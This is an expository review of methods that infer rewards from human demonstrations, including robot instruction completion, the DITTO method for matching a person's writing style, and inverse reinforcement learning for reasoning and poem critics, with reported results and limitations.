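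People often give incomplete instructions, such as "stay away" without saying from what. Hwang and colleagues gave the language model the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points, and asked it to complete the instruction in a way that explained the difference between the paths. If the arm curved round the table, the answer should be "stay away from the table". The completed instructions included the right one 76.4 per cent of the time.

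The table shows how well the language model then marked the relevant numbers.

| Instruction | Share of marked numbers that were relevant | Share of relevant numbers that it marked |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 53% | 91% |
| Vague, then completed | 71% | 88% |
| Clear | 79% | 100% |

If the language model marks the cup as relevant when it isn't, the learner needs some extra demonstrations to rule the cup out. If it marks the laptop as irrelevant, training pushes the reward model to ignore the one thing the person cares about. Completing the instructions reduced only the first kind of error.

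How strictly the learner applies the marks also matters. Hwang and colleagues found that deleting the numbers marked irrelevant beat the ordinary method when the marks were perfect. With the language model's marks, deletion did poorly, especially as the number of demonstrations grew, because more demonstrations can't restore a relevant number that was deleted by mistake. A penalty is safer, since enough demonstrations that clearly depend on the laptop can outweigh a wrong mark.

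With completed instructions, the method scored 21.4 per cent higher on new preferences than the ordinary method did with vague instructions. That gain may be somewhat overstated. The language model completed the instructions five times, and Hwang and colleagues trained on the most accurate set, which they could identify only because they knew the right answers. The test also covered only six preferences, each about a single object.

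Demonstrations can also help correct an instruction. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) uses a model that rewards the robot when images appear to show that the instruction has been carried out. With the original instructions, the model often gave the reward before the robot had finished. The method searches for better wording by checking each version against three expert demonstrations. The improved instructions described what objects look like (a nut became "a gray circular object") or how they should be placed, and they eliminated the premature rewards in those demonstrations. Because the search used the same three demonstrations, this result does not show that the model would withhold the reward after a mistake that no expert makes, such as leaving the nut balanced on the edge of its peg.

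## Teaching a language model from a few written examples

Most people would struggle to describe their own writing style in an instruction, but they could more easily provide a few emails they have written. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) used four to seven texts by one person to adapt a language model to that person's writing. Its method, DITTO, infers a reward from the texts but never represents it as a separate function.

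### Writing as a series of actions

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse-RLignment*, describe this as a decision problem. The state is the prompt and the text so far, an action is the choice of the next token, and the dynamics add that token to the text. A demonstration is a prompt and a person's written response. The reward normally scores the finished text, because half an email is hard to judge. DITTO treats the whole text as a single action.

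The usual way to learn from such demonstrations is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict each token of the person's text from the tokens before it. Sun and van der Schaar show that this is behavioural cloning, so errors can compound when the model continues its own text. An IRL method can train the model on text it generates itself, which is easy to do because the dynamics are known exactly.

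### A thousand comparisons from seven texts

DITTO first fine-tunes the model briefly on the person's texts. The model then writes ten drafts for each of the person's prompts. DITTO assumes that the person's text is better than all ten, much as the automatic labels in the Atari experiments ranked the tester's clips above the learner's. It trains the model on these comparisons, has the improved model write ten new drafts per prompt, and repeats.

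Newer drafts also rank above older ones. About 70 per cent of the comparisons pair the person's text with the newest drafts, 20 per cent pair it with older drafts, and 10 per cent pair newer drafts with older ones. Seven texts and four rounds produce 280 drafts and nearly 1,000 comparisons. The whole process takes about 15 minutes.

When the model wrote all its drafts at the start instead of writing new ones during training, its win rate against other methods fell from 70.1 to 57.3 per cent. Leaving out the comparisons between newer and older drafts lowered the win rate only to 68.1 per cent. Those comparisons rest on the weakest assumption, that newer drafts are better, since the second round on average made the writing slightly worse.

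### Where the reward is

Suppose a model earns a reward r for each text but pays a penalty for departing from a reference model, which in DITTO is the model after the first fine-tuning. The best policy then multiplies the reference model's probability for each text by exp(r/α), where α sets the size of the penalty, and rescales. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = α log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + c(x).

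Here x is the prompt, y the text, π the adapted model and π_ref the reference model. The term c(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when texts written for the same prompt are compared. Every choice of π therefore corresponds to a reward, and DITTO can adjust π directly until the rewards agree with the ranking.

With α = 0.05, the value in the experiments, if training makes each token of the person's 400-token email 5 per cent more likely, the email's reward rises by about 1. If it makes each token of an equally long draft 5 per cent less likely, the draft's reward falls by about 1. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the person's email an 88 per cent chance of being preferred to the draft.

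This is reward inference in a limited sense. As with Cao and colleagues' formula, the reward is high for whatever the policy has become more likely to do. Training a fresh copy of the reference model on this reward would, at best, reproduce the adapted model. A separate reward model may also judge text better than an implicit reward does. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) trained one on a dataset of demonstrated conversations and tested how often it scored the better of two responses higher. It did so more often than the rewards implied by a fine-tuned model and by SPIN, an earlier method whose implicit reward has the same form as DITTO's.

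### Tests with authors and users

Shaikh and colleagues adapted Mistral 7B, a small open model, to 20 existing authors. Ten were students who had written about controversial topics, and ten wrote news articles. The model trained on seven texts per author. GPT-4 then compared two generated texts with a real text by the author and chose the generated text that was more similar to the real one.

In a second study, 16 people each supplied four emails, two for each of two tasks. They then compared generated emails for two new tasks without knowing which method had produced each one. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method won.

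| Method | Students' texts | News articles | User study |
|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 71.7 | 82.5 | 68.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 56.8 | 73.9 | 55.5 |
| GPT-4, given the person's texts | 63.9 | 53.7 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4, with a prompt the user refined | – | – | 46.9 |
| GPT-4, given only the task | 31.9 | 19.4 | 27.3 |

All of DITTO's leads in the table were statistically significant except its lead over GPT-4 with examples on the students' texts. Many of the 16 users were doctoral students with prompting experience, yet the users' own prompts worked slightly worse than giving GPT-4 their emails.

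Most of the benefit came from the first few texts. Compared with using one text, using two raised the win rate on the students' writing by 5 per cent, using three raised it by 11.9 per cent, and using all seven raised it by 15.4 per cent.

One of the researchers also labelled 500 pairs of drafts to compare labels with demonstrations. Labels on the original model's drafts did not bring it close to the researcher's style, because none of those drafts were close to it. Labels on drafts from a fine-tuned model helped, but 500 of them still did not match DITTO with four emails. This test involved only one person, and the four emails were in addition to the earlier training that taught Mistral to write and follow instructions.

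### Style or subject?

Seven articles by a journalist who covers Japanese banks reflect both the journalist's style and subject matter. A reward for mentioning mergers could therefore fit the articles as well as a reward for short, factual sentences. Similarly, a reward for avoiding cups fitted the robot demonstrations because a cup always stood beside the laptop.

DITTO avoids part of this confusion because both texts in a comparison respond to the same prompt. If the prompt is about a bank merger, the model's drafts mention mergers too, so mentioning them does not distinguish the journalist's text from the drafts. But anything the journalist adds unprompted, such as a political opinion or a favourite example, can still be mistaken for style.

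The evidence that DITTO learns style rather than subject matter is stronger for the students than for the journalists. Some of the students' test prompts were on different subjects from the training texts. For example, a test prompt about the Catholic Church followed training on the legalisation of marijuana. GPT-4 could recognise a student's writing 82 per cent of the time when the alternative was another student's text on the same topic. Shaikh and colleagues could not run this check on the news articles, because no two journalists had written for the same prompt. Both DITTO and fine-tuning won more often on news than on the students' texts. This might be because they had learned the journalists' subjects, or only because news style is easier to learn.

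Resemblance is also a poor test of accuracy. In one sample, the adapted model continued a story about two troubled banks with an invented statement by Japan's finance minister. Such articles usually continue this way, and the judge was not checking facts.

In one encouraging example from the user study, a person supplied a slangy email about the film *Tenet*, and the model later wrote a similarly chatty one about a lentil recipe. But every task was to write an email, so the study does not show whether the style would carry over to a report.

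Choosing the texts involves a trade-off. DITTO's advantage over prompting tended to be larger when an author's texts were more alike (a correlation of 0.42, which could be chance with so few authors). But subject and style are hardest to tell apart when the texts are alike in both. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) discuss similar confusions in rewards learned from preference labels in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, and recommend targeted interventions because ordinary data has inherent limits. For the banking journalist, one such intervention could be to request an article about football.

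Training a model on a narrow set of texts can also damage abilities unrelated to those texts. Adapted models often refused to write programs, with replies such as "I have no idea how to write code." The model adapted to one student author solved 13 per cent of programming problems, down from 31 per cent before adaptation. Shaikh and colleagues restored this performance by using the original model to select which requests to pass to the adapted version.

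### Explicit rewards for reasoning

A separate reward model trained to tell human text from model text can easily learn surface differences that have nothing to do with quality. To avoid this, Sun and van der Schaar train it on two sets of model-written text, one from the fine-tuned model and one from the original. The fine-tuned model's text should be better, and the two sets differ less in other ways than human and model text do.

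Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) measured the effect of this problem in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their demonstrations were worked solutions, including human-written ones for school arithmetic and about 7,000 model-written ones for medical questions. When a discriminator separated the expert's solutions from the learner's, a small model trained on its reward solved 31 per cent of new arithmetic problems. When the discriminator instead treated the learner's solutions as good if they reached the expert's answer, the model solved 56 per cent.

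Fanconi and colleagues also added copies of the expert's solutions with errors inserted, so that good style no longer guaranteed a good label. With both changes, the reward's correlation with correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.54, while its correlation with correct formatting fell from 0.28 to 0.11.

They compared the method with fine-tuning for three models on three sets of new questions. With one score per solution, the inferred reward did better than fine-tuning in seven of the nine cases. It gained about 14 to 16 percentage points in the three arithmetic cases, but less than 2 points in the other four, which is within the statistical uncertainty. Scoring every token was less stable, and in one case accuracy dropped to 38 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for fine-tuning.

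The demonstrations also included the correct final answers, which provide much of the information needed to reward arithmetic. Rewarding correct final answers directly did better than using the inferred reward in all nine cases. The inferred reward is more useful on new questions, which have no answer key. When a model wrote 16 solutions to each question, picking the one with the highest inferred reward beat picking at random in 26 of 27 settings. Rewards learned on one subject also helped to choose answers in the others.

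*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) used far more demonstrations. Its critic receives the demonstrated answer and the learner's, reasons about both, and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. The learner earns a full reward if the critic picks the learner's answer and a partial reward for a tie. The table shows results on new problems. For poems, it gives the percentage that GPT-5 preferred to the human original.

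| Task | Demonstrations | Fine-tuning | Learned critic | Reward for correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make 24 from four numbers | 131,000, by GPT-5 | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| Mathematics | 103,000 answers | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poems | 40,000, by people | 5.9 | 25.0 | – |

The poems are the most interesting case because they have no answer key. But the critic's judgments kept changing during training, and Cai and colleagues could not extract a stable set of criteria from it. Training therefore produced a model that writes better poems, but no usable account of what makes a poem good. Neither study shows whether an explicit reward could work with seven demonstrations.

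### When the model's text is better

DITTO ranks the person's text above every draft. Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that the person's text need only be better on average. If a draft is better, training still makes the model less likely to produce it.

Cai and colleagues' results suggest that this can do harm. They also tested a procedure close to DITTO's, with three rounds in which the demonstrated answer always ranked above the learner's. In mathematics, it lowered accuracy from 42.3 per cent after fine-tuning to 36.9 per cent in the best round, below the original model's 44.2 per cent. A likely reason is that many of the learner's answers were already correct, so training penalised answers that were as correct as the demonstrations. On poems, where the human text was usually better, the procedure did about as well as fine-tuning, and with a smaller model it did better.

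Allowing ties seems to help. Late in training, the critic declared a tie in about 70 per cent of comparisons. When Cai and colleagues removed ties, a small model's mathematics accuracy fell from 41.3 to 38.6 per cent, though the difference is not much larger than the uncertainty in each figure. Ties would not be enough for the poems. If GPT-5's judgements are right, a quarter of the trained model's poems were better than the human ones, and a fixed ranking would mislabel all of that quarter. But GPT-5 may overrate poems by another language model.

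The ranking is safer when the aim is to sound like a particular person, because that person's own text is then close to the best answer by definition. DITTO's users had started from GPT-4's drafts and typically changed nearly half of the text, so they preferred their version to at least one draft. But they never compared the adapted model's emails with emails of their own for the new tasks. Some might have preferred the model's, especially for an email they found hard to write.
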